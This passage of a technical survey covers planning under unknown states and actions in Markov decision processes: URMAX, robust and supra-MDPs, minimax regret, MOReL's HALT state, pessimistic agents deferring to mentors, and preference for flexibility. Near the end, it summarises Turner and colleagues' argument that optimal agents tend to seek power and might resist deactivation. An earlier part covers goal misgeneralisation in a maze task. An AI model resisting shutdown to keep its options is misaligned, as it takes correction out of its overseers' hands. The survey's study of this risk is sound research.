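The probability that the agent has not found the action is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.545 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred. It approaches one half but never falls below it, so an agent that explores forever still has a 50% chance of never finding the action. If the known action gives a reward of 10 and the missing one gives 30, no strategy can have an expected reward above 20 per step.

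The agent can learn to act near-optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent will learn to do so.

The proof bounds the chance of permanent failure, which is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, t). Since 1 − x is at most e^(−x) for any x of at least 0, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the discovery probabilities D(1, t). When the sum grows without limit, the chance of permanent failure is therefore zero. For the other direction, suppose the discovery probability never exceeds some c below 1. Then 1 − x is at least (1 − c)^(x/c) for every x from 0 to c, so the product is at least (1 − c) raised to the power of the sum divided by c. When the sum is finite, this lower bound is positive, and so is the chance of permanent failure. In the example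 above, the sum is about 0.645 and c is 1/4, so the bounds are about 0.476 and 0.525, and the true chance of permanent failure is 0.5.

| Discovery probability D(1, t) | Sum over all attempts | Chance of failure after 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.505 |
| 1/(t + 1) | Infinite | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | Infinite | 0.349 | 0.00003 |

How fast the sum grows determines how long learning takes. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) restates the result that the agent can learn in polynomial time exactly when the sum over the first T attempts grows at least as fast as a constant multiple of the logarithm of T. Both infinite sums in the table meet this condition. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the agent still learns eventually, but it may need exponential time.

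### How long to keep looking

After many failures, an agent that does not know how many actions exist cannot tell whether it has found them all or has been unlucky. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, extends R-MAX with a rule for when to stop. The agent explores in each state until it has failed K₀ times, where K₀ is the smallest number of attempts for which

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ).

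Here N is an upper bound on the number of states, and δ is the allowed probability that the whole algorithm fails. After exploring fails K₀ times in a state, the agent sets the reward for "explore" in that state to minus infinity, so it never explores there again.

Suppose the discovery probability is always 0.1, there are at most 10 states and δ is 0.05. Then ln(4 × 10/0.05) = ln 800 ≈ 6.68. Each attempt adds 0.1 to the sum, so K₀ is 67. By the bound used in the proof, the chance of missing an action in a given state after 67 attempts is at most 1/800, or 0.00125. The exact figure is 0.9⁶⁷, about 0.0009. If the discovery probability is 0.01, K₀ rises to 669.

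URMAX works without being given the number of states, the number of actions or the maximum reward. It starts with low guesses for all of them and runs repeatedly, raising each guess by 1 every time. Between runs it follows the best policy found so far for long enough to make up for the reward it lost while exploring. Raising the guesses also fixes the problem of the agent that guesses 10.5 in the running example. Its guess rises to 11.5 whether or not it sees a higher reward, so "junction" is then worth 10.5 and the agent goes to open the door.

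The agent needs to know D. Halpern and colleagues describe D as the agent's subjective probability of finding a new action, but the guarantee holds only if this estimate is no higher than the true probability. If an agent believes the probability is 0.1 and it is really 0.01, 67 attempts will miss an existing action 51% of the time. URMAX gets further chances only by restarting with larger guesses. D is also hard to estimate, because an agent that has never found a hidden action has little evidence to go on.

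Halpern and colleagues also show why a larger number of missing actions must not make discovery harder. In their counterexample, it does: the probability of finding a new action on attempt t when j are missing is 1/(t + j). The reward for the best action equals the total number of actions. If the agent knows that there are at most ten actions, 190 failed attempts are enough to make it 95% sure that it has missed nothing. Without an upper limit, it can never be sure, because after t failures there might still be 9t actions left to find, and the chance of t failures in a row would then have been 90%.

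The rule for K₀ ignores both the reward lost by looking and the value of what the agent might find. This makes sense over unlimited time, because any lasting improvement eventually outweighs the reward lost in the search, but less so for an agent that faces the fork only once and is certain it is in environment 1. Suppose each look for a hidden door lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.1. If the agent expects the door to lead to a reward of 12, which is 2 more than at site A, the expected gain from one look is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, less than the 0.5 it would lose. If it expects a reward of 30, the expected gain is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and it should look.

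### Whether unknown states are really the easier problem

Halpern and colleagues think missing states do little harm because R-MAX can already handle them if the agent knows which actions it can take. The algorithm needs an upper limit on the number of states, but the agent does not have to know in advance what they are. When the agent reaches a new state, it adds it to its list and treats every action there as untried.

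That much is right, but the guarantee behind it depends on several conditions. The agent must recognise which state it is in, even when the state is new, and must be able to recover from its mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz explain the need for recovery with a state in which one action is right and any other leads somewhere bad. An agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which action is right until it has tried the others, so it can learn only if it can return to that state. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore think their results are mainly of interest where the agent can get from any state to any other without too much difficulty.

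The theorems still hold in environments with dead ends because they score a policy by its long-run average reward from the worst possible starting state. Suppose the door at the junction opens onto a pit where the agent stays forever and earns nothing, while an agent that avoids the pit can earn 10 per step. The pit is one of the possible starting states, and every policy earns 0 from there, so even the best policy scores 0. By this standard, an agent that walks into the pit at the first opportunity has acted near-optimally. Kearns and Singh also offer another definition for such environments, which only requires the agent to have a near-optimal policy for the state where it ends up, and an agent in the pit meets that standard too.

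The guarantees also assume that early losses stop mattering. This is true when reward is averaged over unlimited time, because any finite loss averages out to zero, but not when reward is discounted. Kearns and Singh note that an agent with discounted reward cannot make up for its "youthful mistakes". With γ = 0.9, for instance, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the total weight, so an agent that spends them exploring may lose most of the reward it could have earned.

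Rong and colleagues apply the theory to robots, for which falls and crashes are serious. They avoid the problem by defining an action as useless if it destroys the robot, leaves it in an uncontrollable state or changes nothing, and by having "explore" reveal only useful actions. A robot becomes aware of an action when someone programs it in or when the robot simulates it. In their experiment, a humanoid robot learned several ways of walking forwards and backwards, some efficient and some not. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can discover actions nobody gave it, but it does not show that a robot can safely discover which actions would wreck it, because the model assumes the robot can identify those before performing them.

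None of these guarantees protects an agent that opens the door only once. Its choice depends on the number 12 that somebody assigned to the placeholder.

### Learning about missing variables from an expert

An agent may also learn what it is missing from someone who already knows, an approach Innes and Lascarides develop in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*. In a factored MDP, a state is a list of variables, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has an umbrella. The agent starts out aware of only some of the variables and actions. It cannot observe a variable it is unaware of, so situations that differ in important ways may look the same to it.

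Innes and Lascarides considered using Doshi-Velez's infinite POMDP but saw two drawbacks. Existing versions do not address the discovery of new actions. Their hidden states also have no explicit meaning, so the agent cannot ask anyone about them.

Their agent instead gets help from an expert in three ways:

- If the agent is doing badly, the expert tells it that a different action would have been better. This action may be one the agent has never heard of.
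- Two pieces of advice may seem to conflict. For example, the expert might recommend fetching an umbrella on one occasion and going straight out on another, when both situations look identical to the agent. The agent infers that it is missing a variable and asks what was different. The expert might then mention the rain.
- The agent may receive different rewards in what looks like the same state. It then asks which other variable affects the reward.

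In the last two cases, the agent learns from a contradiction that its model has a gap. It doesn't need a placeholder state or an estimate of how much remains undiscovered, but it must assume that rewards depend only on the state and never vary by chance.

When the agent learns of a new variable, it keeps much of what it believed before. In the experiments, it left 90% of its probability on its earlier hypotheses about what influences each variable and gave 10% to versions that include the new variable. It also kept its estimate of each state's value until experience changed it.

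Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss compared with the best policy eventually falls to or below the expert's tolerance, which is the loss the expert will accept without stepping in. The proof assumes that the expert knows the true MDP and is never wrong, that the best policy always ends an episode, and that every variable matters to the best policy.

The method was tested on two standard problems. In Coffee Robot, a robot buys coffee for its owner and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. The problem has 6 variables and 4 actions, giving 256 state-action pairs. The agent began with one action (moving) and one variable (whether the owner has coffee), and results were averaged over 50 runs of 1,000 steps. In Factory, an agent shapes, paints and joins parts to meet a demand for high or low quality. It has 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 state-action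 pairs. The agent began with four actions and knew only whether the parts were connected, and results were averaged over 20 runs of 10,000 steps.

The agent converged on the best policy in both problems. A version that discarded its model after each discovery was slower in both, though it also reached the best policy in Coffee Robot. A more tolerant expert revealed less. In Coffee Robot, an agent with a tolerant expert typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, but this had little effect on its total reward. Tolerance had a larger effect in Factory, where the agent had more to discover.

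These results show that an agent can add new variables and actions to a large model without starting again. They do not show how much it could discover alone, since every agent that began with gaps in its model had an expert to fill them. Mistakes were also temporary, because the agent restarted in a random state after each episode. The method suits an agent whose teacher knows more than it does, but the expert cannot tell the agent about site C if the site is missing from the expert's model too.

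## Planning for the worst case

At p = 0.95, an agent that averages over the two environments takes the direct road, which is worth 9.5 against 9 for the junction. If the agent is in environment 2, it gets nothing. A worst-case planner instead judges each action by its lowest total reward across the environments the planner considers possible. That total is 0 for "direct" and 9 for "junction", so the planner goes to the junction. If p = 0.95 is correct, this choice earns 0.5 less on average than the direct road, but it earns 9 in either environment.

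### The case against a single prior

The averaging agent switches roads at p = 0.9. If its evidence supports 0.85 and 0.95 equally well, its choice of road depends on a value of p that it picked arbitrarily. Using a uniform distribution over the possibilities does not fix this. For the car of unknown mass that Badings and colleagues describe, a uniform distribution over mass implies a non-uniform one over the acceleration that a given force produces, and the agent has no reason to make one uniform rather than the other.

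A similar problem arises when an analyst estimates the transition probabilities from past records. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes the usual practice of computing the best policy as though these estimates were exact. Because the best policy can be very sensitive to the probabilities, it may perform much worse in practice than calculated.

An agent that knows only that p lies between 0.85 and 0.97 can be sure that "direct" is worth at least 8.5 and "junction" is worth 9. If it chooses once and cannot absorb a bad result, the junction is a reasonable choice. A Bayesian can reply that doubt about p changes nothing in a choice like this one, because an agent that thinks 0.85 and 0.97 equally likely should act as though p were 0.91 and go direct. This reply assumes that the agent has grounds for treating the two values as equally likely.

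### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set. For every state s and action a, the set P(s, a) contains all the distributions over next states that the planner considers possible, without ranking them. Iyengar developed the theory of this model, and so did Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. The planner imagines an adversary who sees its policy and then picks the distributions that give the lowest expected return. It chooses the policy for which that lowest return is highest. The Bellman equation gains an inner minimum:

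V(s) = maxₐ min_q [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ q(s′) · V(s′) ],

where q ranges over the set P(s, a).

In the earlier example, with two weekends to go, a sick Sam preferred relaxing, worth 4.8, to partying, worth 4.24. The 4.8 depends on his recovery probability being exactly 0.5. If he knows only that this probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, relaxing is worth 0.8 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) = 4.16 in the worst case, so he parties.

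*Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes how to build these sets from a record of past transitions. Each set contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, and the planner then finds the policy with the best worst case over that set.

Iyengar tested sets of this kind on randomly generated problems in which the agent either stops and collects a reward or continues and incurs a penalty. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were exactly right. If the true probabilities were the worst the sets allowed, it earned more than two and a half times as much. The second result favors the robust policy because the test used the same worst case the policy was designed for. The 15% is more informative, as a rough estimate of how much reward the robust policy gives up when the estimates are right, though it comes from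 three simulation runs that Iyengar calls preliminary.

Planning for the worst case can also take more computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, reported that their version added practically none. In Iyengar's tests, which used unoptimised code, the worst-case version of one standard method took 8.8 seconds instead of 4.7 with 500 states, and 650 seconds instead of 136 with 2,000.

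### How much freedom the adversary has

The robust Bellman equation works backwards one state at a time. This gives the right answer only if the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choices at any other. This condition is called rectangularity.

The two environments in the running example violate it, because site A gives a reward of 0 only in the environment where site B gives 10. If a modeller ignored this link and specified "0 or 10" separately for each site, the adversary could make both sites worthless. Backward induction would then value the fork at 0, "junction" at −1 and "direct" at 0, so the worst-case planner would go direct, the road it avoided when it compared whole environments. The modeller can repair the model by splitting the fork into two states, one for each signpost, and fixing the rewards beyond each. The adversary then chooses only which signpost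 the agent meets. Either one leads to a site with a reward of 10, so "junction" is worth 9 again.

Rectangularity also lets the adversary pick a new recovery probability for Sam every weekend, even if the real one is fixed. The sets in the equation never shrink, so the planner places no value on what it might learn from an action. Iyengar accepts that the assumption is not always appropriate and calls it "particularly troublesome" for processes that never end. He finds the effects less serious if the agent must use the same rule at every step.

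### Supra-MDPs

A supra-MDP has almost the same structure as a robust MDP. Its transition function gives, for each state and action, a credal set, which is a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. Supra-MDPs come from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may all be too simple to describe the true world exactly. A supra-MDP counts as true if, at every step, the next state follows some distribution in the credal set for the current state and action, and that distribution may depend on the whole history.

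Giving a range of probabilities allows a model to leave out detail without being wrong. For example, the drone controller that cannot see its battery level might complete a trip with probability 0.99 on a full battery and 0.6 on a low one. A model with a single "ready to fly" state cannot give one correct probability. A supra-MDP can give the range from 0.6 to 0.99, which is correct at every battery level if the probabilities for intermediate levels also fall within it. Any minimum return that the controller can guarantee in this smaller model therefore also holds in the full model, which includes battery level.

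Supra-MDPs partly answer the objection that a Bayesian agent's hypotheses may all be wrong, since a set only has to be wide enough to include the truth. But a wider set can make a worst-case planner more cautious. For example, a modeller could represent site C as a single state, "behind the door", whose payoff may be anything from −1,000 to 30. The planner would treat that state as worth −1,000 and avoid it.

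### Regret and conditional value at risk

A worst-case planner ignores how probable each environment in its set is. It takes the junction at p = 0.95 and would still take it at p = 0.999999, unless someone removed environment 2 from the set.

An environment in which nothing the planner does matters much can also change its choice. Suppose that in a third possible environment both sites are empty. "Junction" now has a worst case of −1 and "direct" has a worst case of 0, so the planner switches to the direct road and loses its protection against environment 2.

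Minimax regret avoids this by picking the action whose largest regret across the environments is smallest. Regret is how much less the agent gets than the best policy for the actual environment would have. In environment 2 the best policy gets 9 and "direct" gets 0, so "direct" has a regret of 9. In environment 1 the best policy gets 10 and "junction" gets 9, so "junction" has a regret of 1.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both sites empty | Lowest total | Largest regret |
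|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Junction | 9 | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The empty environment barely affects the comparison, because no policy does well there. (An agent that may randomise can do slightly better. If it goes direct one time in ten, its largest expected regret is 0.9.)

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, keeps the probabilities but averages over only the worst part of the distribution. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give a formula that works for any distribution of returns X:

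CVaR(X) = max over σ of [ σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) ],

where 1 − α is the share of outcomes that counts as the tail. Take the worst tenth of outcomes on the direct road at p = 0.95. Half of that tenth pays 0 and half pays 10, so the CVaR is 5. The formula agrees: with σ = 10 it gives 10 − 0.5/0.1 = 5. "Junction" is worth 9 in every case, so the agent takes it. It would go direct only if its tail included more than half of all outcomes.

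Value at risk, an older measure, is only the return that the agent reaches or exceeds with probability α. At α = 0.9 the direct road scores 10, despite its 5% chance of returning nothing. Javed and colleagues reject value at risk partly because it can miss such rare disasters. They also note that pure worst-case planning can be overly pessimistic, and they maximise a weighted mixture of the average and the CVaR. When the CVaR covers the worst tenth of outcomes, the mixture favours the direct road if the average has a weight above 8/9.

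Unlike CVaR, minimax regret does not require a prior, but it does require knowing the best achievable return in each environment, which is often hard to find.

### Minimax regret in training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to choose an agent's training environments. In one of its tasks, a simulated mouse has to find the cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse that runs to the corner still navigates skilfully, but goes to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

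Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. Running to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average return may produce a mouse that seeks the cheese or one that always runs to the corner. Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where regret can be as high as 1. The mouse sees the whole maze before it moves, so some policy has zero regret in every maze. A policy within 0.01 of the minimax optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.01 in every maze.

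In the maze experiments, training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced the wrong behaviour in two of three tasks unless about 10% of the mazes distinguished the two goals. The third task needed about 1%. In the task with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes distinguished the goals. The strongest method, which used exact regret values from a maze solver, succeeded in every task at every positive share of such mazes tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

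Without the solver, the adversary had to estimate the best possible return from the highest score so far. In a harder task with keys and chests, high scores were so rare in the informative mazes that the estimates were misleading, and the method did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also had trouble when no training maze separated the goals, unless it could create such mazes by editing others. Minimax regret therefore protects well against environments that are rare in training, but offers little protection against those the adversary cannot produce.

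### Placeholder states that repel

A planner may do badly with an inaccurate model because it tends to choose options whose value the model overestimates. Suppose the fork has ten doors, each hiding a site with a reward of 8, and the agent's estimate for each is independently 5 too high or 5 too low, with equal chance. At least one estimate will almost certainly be 13. An agent in environment 1 that plans with these estimates will go through a door with an estimate of 13, predicting a total of 12 but getting 7. The direct road would have given it 10.

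Unknown outcomes are a serious problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try an action to see what happens. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) adds a placeholder state called HALT. It learns a model from the data and labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. In practice, it trains four neural networks on the same data and labels a pair unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. Every unknown pair leads to HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a large penalty at every step. R-MAX uses the same construction, but with a reward in place of the penalty.

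A policy's value in this pessimistic model is approximately a lower bound on its value in the real environment. In return, the agent may miss the best policy if that policy passes through anything unknown. With plenty of data and exact planning, the shortfall is at most

2 · Rmax / (1 − γ) × E[γ^T],

where Rmax is the largest possible reward and T is the step at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. With Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 11.8 if T is always 5 and about 0.1 if T is always 50. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm restricted to the same data can do much better. The missing data are therefore responsible for much of the loss, and an optimistic agent with the same records would have no way to fill the gap.

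They tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, with five datasets for each. It had the best average score in 12 of the 20 combinations, while the next best algorithm led in 5. Planning in the learned model without the penalty worked at first, but with three of the robots performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of improvement. The method's score also depended heavily on the data. For a four-legged robot, it was 3,663 with records from a partly trained controller and 1,001 with records from a random one.

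Later work varies the penalty. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL's sharp division with MOPO, a method that instead subtracts penalties from the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the absorbing state but gives it a reward of 0. A reward of 0 deters the agent only if it expects a higher return elsewhere. In a task where every further step gives a reward of −1, the absorbing state would attract the agent because entering it stops the losses.

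If an agent at the junction is certain that it is in environment 1 and gives the door a value of −12, it still values the fork at 10, as it would if there were no door. It takes the direct route and never finds out what it missed by not using the door.

### An agent that defers to a mentor

Kidambi and colleagues' agent needs a record of earlier behaviour. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent that learns as it acts. The agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models. At each step it selects models in descending order of probability until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then plans for the worst case among them.

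At p = 0.95, an agent with β = 0.9 needs only environment 1 to pass the threshold, so it takes the direct route. An agent with β = 0.96 must also include environment 2, so it goes to the junction. An agent with a prior can therefore use the threshold to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to plan for.

A pessimistic agent hardly explores, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

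Their main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened. Suppose a model matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before E can distinguish this model from the true world, so the agent can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent plans for, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor. Nobody has to recognise E as bad or even describe it, but the agent's class of models must include this one.

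The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β) / (c · w), where w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the twin's weight as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this probability below 5% requires β to be at least 0.9999995. A long period under the mentor's control can raise w before the agent starts to act. With w at 0.5, a β of 0.999975 is enough.

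The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never open the door at the junction unless the mentor has opened it first. Once the mentor has opened it and found site C, the agent has seen the twin's prediction fail and can go there itself. The mentor therefore has to do the dangerous exploring, and the theorem does not protect against disasters the mentor causes.

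Cohen and Hutter acknowledge other limits: the agent is intractable except with very simple classes of models, the true world must be among its models, and the performance results don't cover how long learning takes. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Whether the unknown should attract or repel

Cohen and Hutter based their agent on an earlier optimistic one, which plans for the best case among its models instead of the worst. Optimism and pessimism lead to opposite choices about the door, and neither is right in general. Suppose an agent is certain it is in environment 1, makes 100 runs, and remembers what it finds. If it is optimistic, it opens the door on the first run and does so again only if that was worthwhile. If it is pessimistic, it takes the direct route every time.

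| Behind the door | Optimist's total | Pessimist's total |
|---|---|---|
| A site that pays 30 | 2,900 | 1,000 |
| A site that pays nothing | 989 | 1,000 |
| A pit that ends all the runs | −1 | 1,000 |

The first two rows support optimism, because the optimist makes its mistake only once, while the pessimist repeats its own on every run without finding out. The third row supports pessimism, because there the optimist learns that it was wrong but can't use what it learned. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps of this kind make general guarantees of low regret impossible.

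A minimax-regret planner considers both the lowest and highest possible rewards. In a single run, if the site behind the door gives a reward between 0 and 30, the largest regret is 11 for opening the door and 19 for leaving it shut, so the planner opens it. If the reward could instead be as low as −1,000, the largest regret from opening the door is 1,011, so the planner leaves it shut. This approach seems more sensible than always assuming the best or the worst, but the planner's choice depends on how low a reward someone thought to include in the range.

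The most important factors in a given problem are whether the agent can recover from a mistake and how often it can use what it learns. In a single run, opening the door increases the expected reward only if the chance of a site with a reward of 30 is above 37%, assuming the alternatives give no reward. Over 100 runs without a pit, a chance of 0.6% is enough. If there may be a pit, each percentage point of that risk raises the required chance of the good site by about half a percentage point.

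The answer can also change if the agent can learn about the door with little effort or risk. It could look through a window, ask a mentor or try the door in a reliable simulator, while still assuming the worst about walking through it.

The agent doesn't need exact probabilities for this. Suppose it can only put the chance of the good site at 5% or more and the chance of the pit at 8% or less. In the worst case within those ranges, opening the door has an expected total of about 1,005 over the 100 runs, compared with 1,000 for going direct, so even a worst-case planner should open it.

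## Keeping options open for needs not yet known

An agent that does not know what states lie ahead, or what it will want when it reaches them, may still prefer actions that leave it more choices. People often plan this way. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) notes that contracts typically assign broad rights instead of prescribing an action for every event, and that lawmakers leave constitutions vague so that they can be adapted to new circumstances.

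### Choosing a menu now and a dish later

The economic theory of this preference starts with Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. An agent first chooses a set of options, which later authors call a menu, and then picks one option from it. For example, a diner might have to choose today the menu for a dinner several months away. If she knew exactly what she would want that night, she would value a menu only as much as its best dish, so she would never prefer a menu of fish and steak to both a menu of fish alone and a menu of steak alone. If she does prefer the longer menu to both, she must be unsure of her future taste.

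Kreps assumes that the agent can rank all menus consistently, and adds two substantive axioms. One is that extra options never make a menu worse. The other is that if adding fish to a menu makes no difference, adding fish to any longer version of that menu makes no difference either. Any ranking of a finite set of menus that satisfies these axioms has the form

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s),

where the sum runs over a set of states s and the maximum is over the options b in menu x. Each s is a "subjective state", a taste the agent might turn out to have. The agent acts as if it will learn its taste, pick the best item for that taste, and value the menu by the total. Kreps does not give the agent a list of states at the outset. He derives one from its ranking of menus.

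The fork in the running example offers a menu of two sites. Each entry below is a payoff multiplied by the probability of its environment, with p = 0.6.

| Menu | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Site B only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both sites | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Flexibility is therefore worth 4, the same as the value of the information at the fork.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher named this kind of gain quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of land when development is irreversible and better information about its benefits will arrive later. A planner who compares expected benefits today without accounting for that later information will develop too readily, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

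Flexibility has this value only if the agent learns something before it chooses. If the signpost at the fork is right 80% of the time, following it earns 8 on average, so flexibility is worth 2. At 60% accuracy, the agent can do no better than pick site A, and the second site adds nothing.

Extra options can even do harm, because a person may want to avoid temptation or may find a long menu hard to analyse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) therefore drops the axiom that longer menus are never worse. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) relaxes both of Kreps's substantive axioms and still obtains a representation that is a sum over states.

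### Whether the agent foresees its subjective states

If an agent's choice of menus reveals the futures it has in mind, an observer could in principle measure how much it expects not to know. Kreps's theorem does not allow this, because many different sets of states can fit the same ranking. Suppose a diner simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones, and the possible dishes are soup, fish and steak. She might have three possible tastes, each of which values one dish at 1 and the others at 0. Or she might have three tastes that each rank all the dishes:

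| | Soup | Fish | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Taste 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Taste 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 under the simple tastes and 6, 8 and 9 under the tastes in the table, so the ranking is the same.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose a diner can choose soup or a coin toss between fish and steak, and a coin toss between soup and fish is then added. With the simple tastes, the menu is worth 2 with or without the addition. With the tastes in the table, its value rises from 7.5 to 8, because a diner with taste 2 prefers the new lottery. If every future taste follows expected-utility theory, choices between such menus identify the set of tastes essentially uniquely.

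Standard versions of the theory cannot separate an agent's beliefs from the strength of its tastes. The 6 and 4 in the running example could come from payoffs of 10 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, or from payoffs of 12 and 8 with equal probabilities. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out this problem and lets the choice of menu depend on observable facts in order to recover the agent's beliefs.

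Kreps later reinterpreted his theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies, but the agent it describes has a complete and coherent view of its possible future tastes. Dekel and colleagues themselves raise the deeper objection that if the agent foresees every way it might feel about the outcome, it is doubtful that anything remains unforeseen. They say only that the agent behaves as if it had this foresight, and take no position on whether it does.

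An agent can reasonably treat payoffs as foreseeable even when it cannot foresee the events behind them. The 1998 survey describes someone who can buy an umbrella, save her money or invest it in Haiti. She has never thought about a revolution there, which would turn the investment's gain of 10 into a loss of 100. She could still treat every combination of payoffs from the three options as a possible state, including combinations in which the investment loses 100. Similarly, an agent can allow for a payoff of 29 from the junction without having thought of site C.

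The agent must still include 29 in its range and give it some weight. If it assigned 29 zero probability, it would see no advantage in keeping the road open. Zero probability also wouldn't capture unawareness because, as Dekel and colleagues explain, merely hearing that an unforeseen event "might or might not happen" can change the agent's decision.

Kochov (2010), in *A Model of Limited Foresight*, supports the objection by proving that any model that is both recursive and consequentialist implies perfect foresight. A recursive model values a plan through the value of its continuation, and a consequentialist model ignores what might have happened but did not. This matters for MDPs because the Bellman equation is recursive. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends Kreps's approach to repeated choice and arrives at Bellman equations in which the agent is uncertain about its future tastes.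 An agent that plans this way can value options it may come to want, but on Kochov's account it must also foresee every contingency.

The agent must also know its options. Kreps's agent can be unsure whether it will like site C, but only if site C is on the menu. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* observes that most of this literature assumes that decision makers know their available actions, and questions whether anyone, including the modeller, could know all the possible states.

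### Average value over many rewards

In an MDP, each state comes with a menu of futures that the agent can reach from it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the worth of that menu by drawing reward functions at random and asking how well an optimal agent would do with each. They define

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],

where R is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, V*(s) is the highest value attainable from s under that R, and E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the figure finite as γ approaches 1.

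Suppose an agent stays forever at whichever site it reaches and collects that site's reward at every step. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At site A the agent has no choice left, so the POWER of site A is the average of one draw, 1/2. At the fork the agent can pick the better of two sites, so POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. A third site beyond the fork would raise this to 3/4, and each further option would add less than the one before. The reward functions play the same role here as Kreps's subjective states.

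POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in it gives reward only at site A, being at site A has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore use a symmetry argument that works for any starting distribution.

Suppose the direct road leads only to site A, while the junction leads only to sites B and C. The agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time, so the penalty at the junction does not matter. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the sites in six ways. The direct road is better in the two assignments where site A has the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of sites A and B in each of these gives an assignment where the junction is better. The junction is also better in the two assignments where site C has the highest reward, so it is better in four of the six.

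The general theorem replaces single sites with the long-run patterns of states an agent can settle into. Suppose the patterns available after one action include a copy of those available after another. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of patterns as favour the smaller one. With discounting, the result needs a much stricter match between the two sets of futures.

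Turner and colleagues apply this to agents that someone can switch off. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward therefore does best by staying alive. They worry that an AI agent might resist deactivation for the same reason.

### What the symmetry argument leaves out

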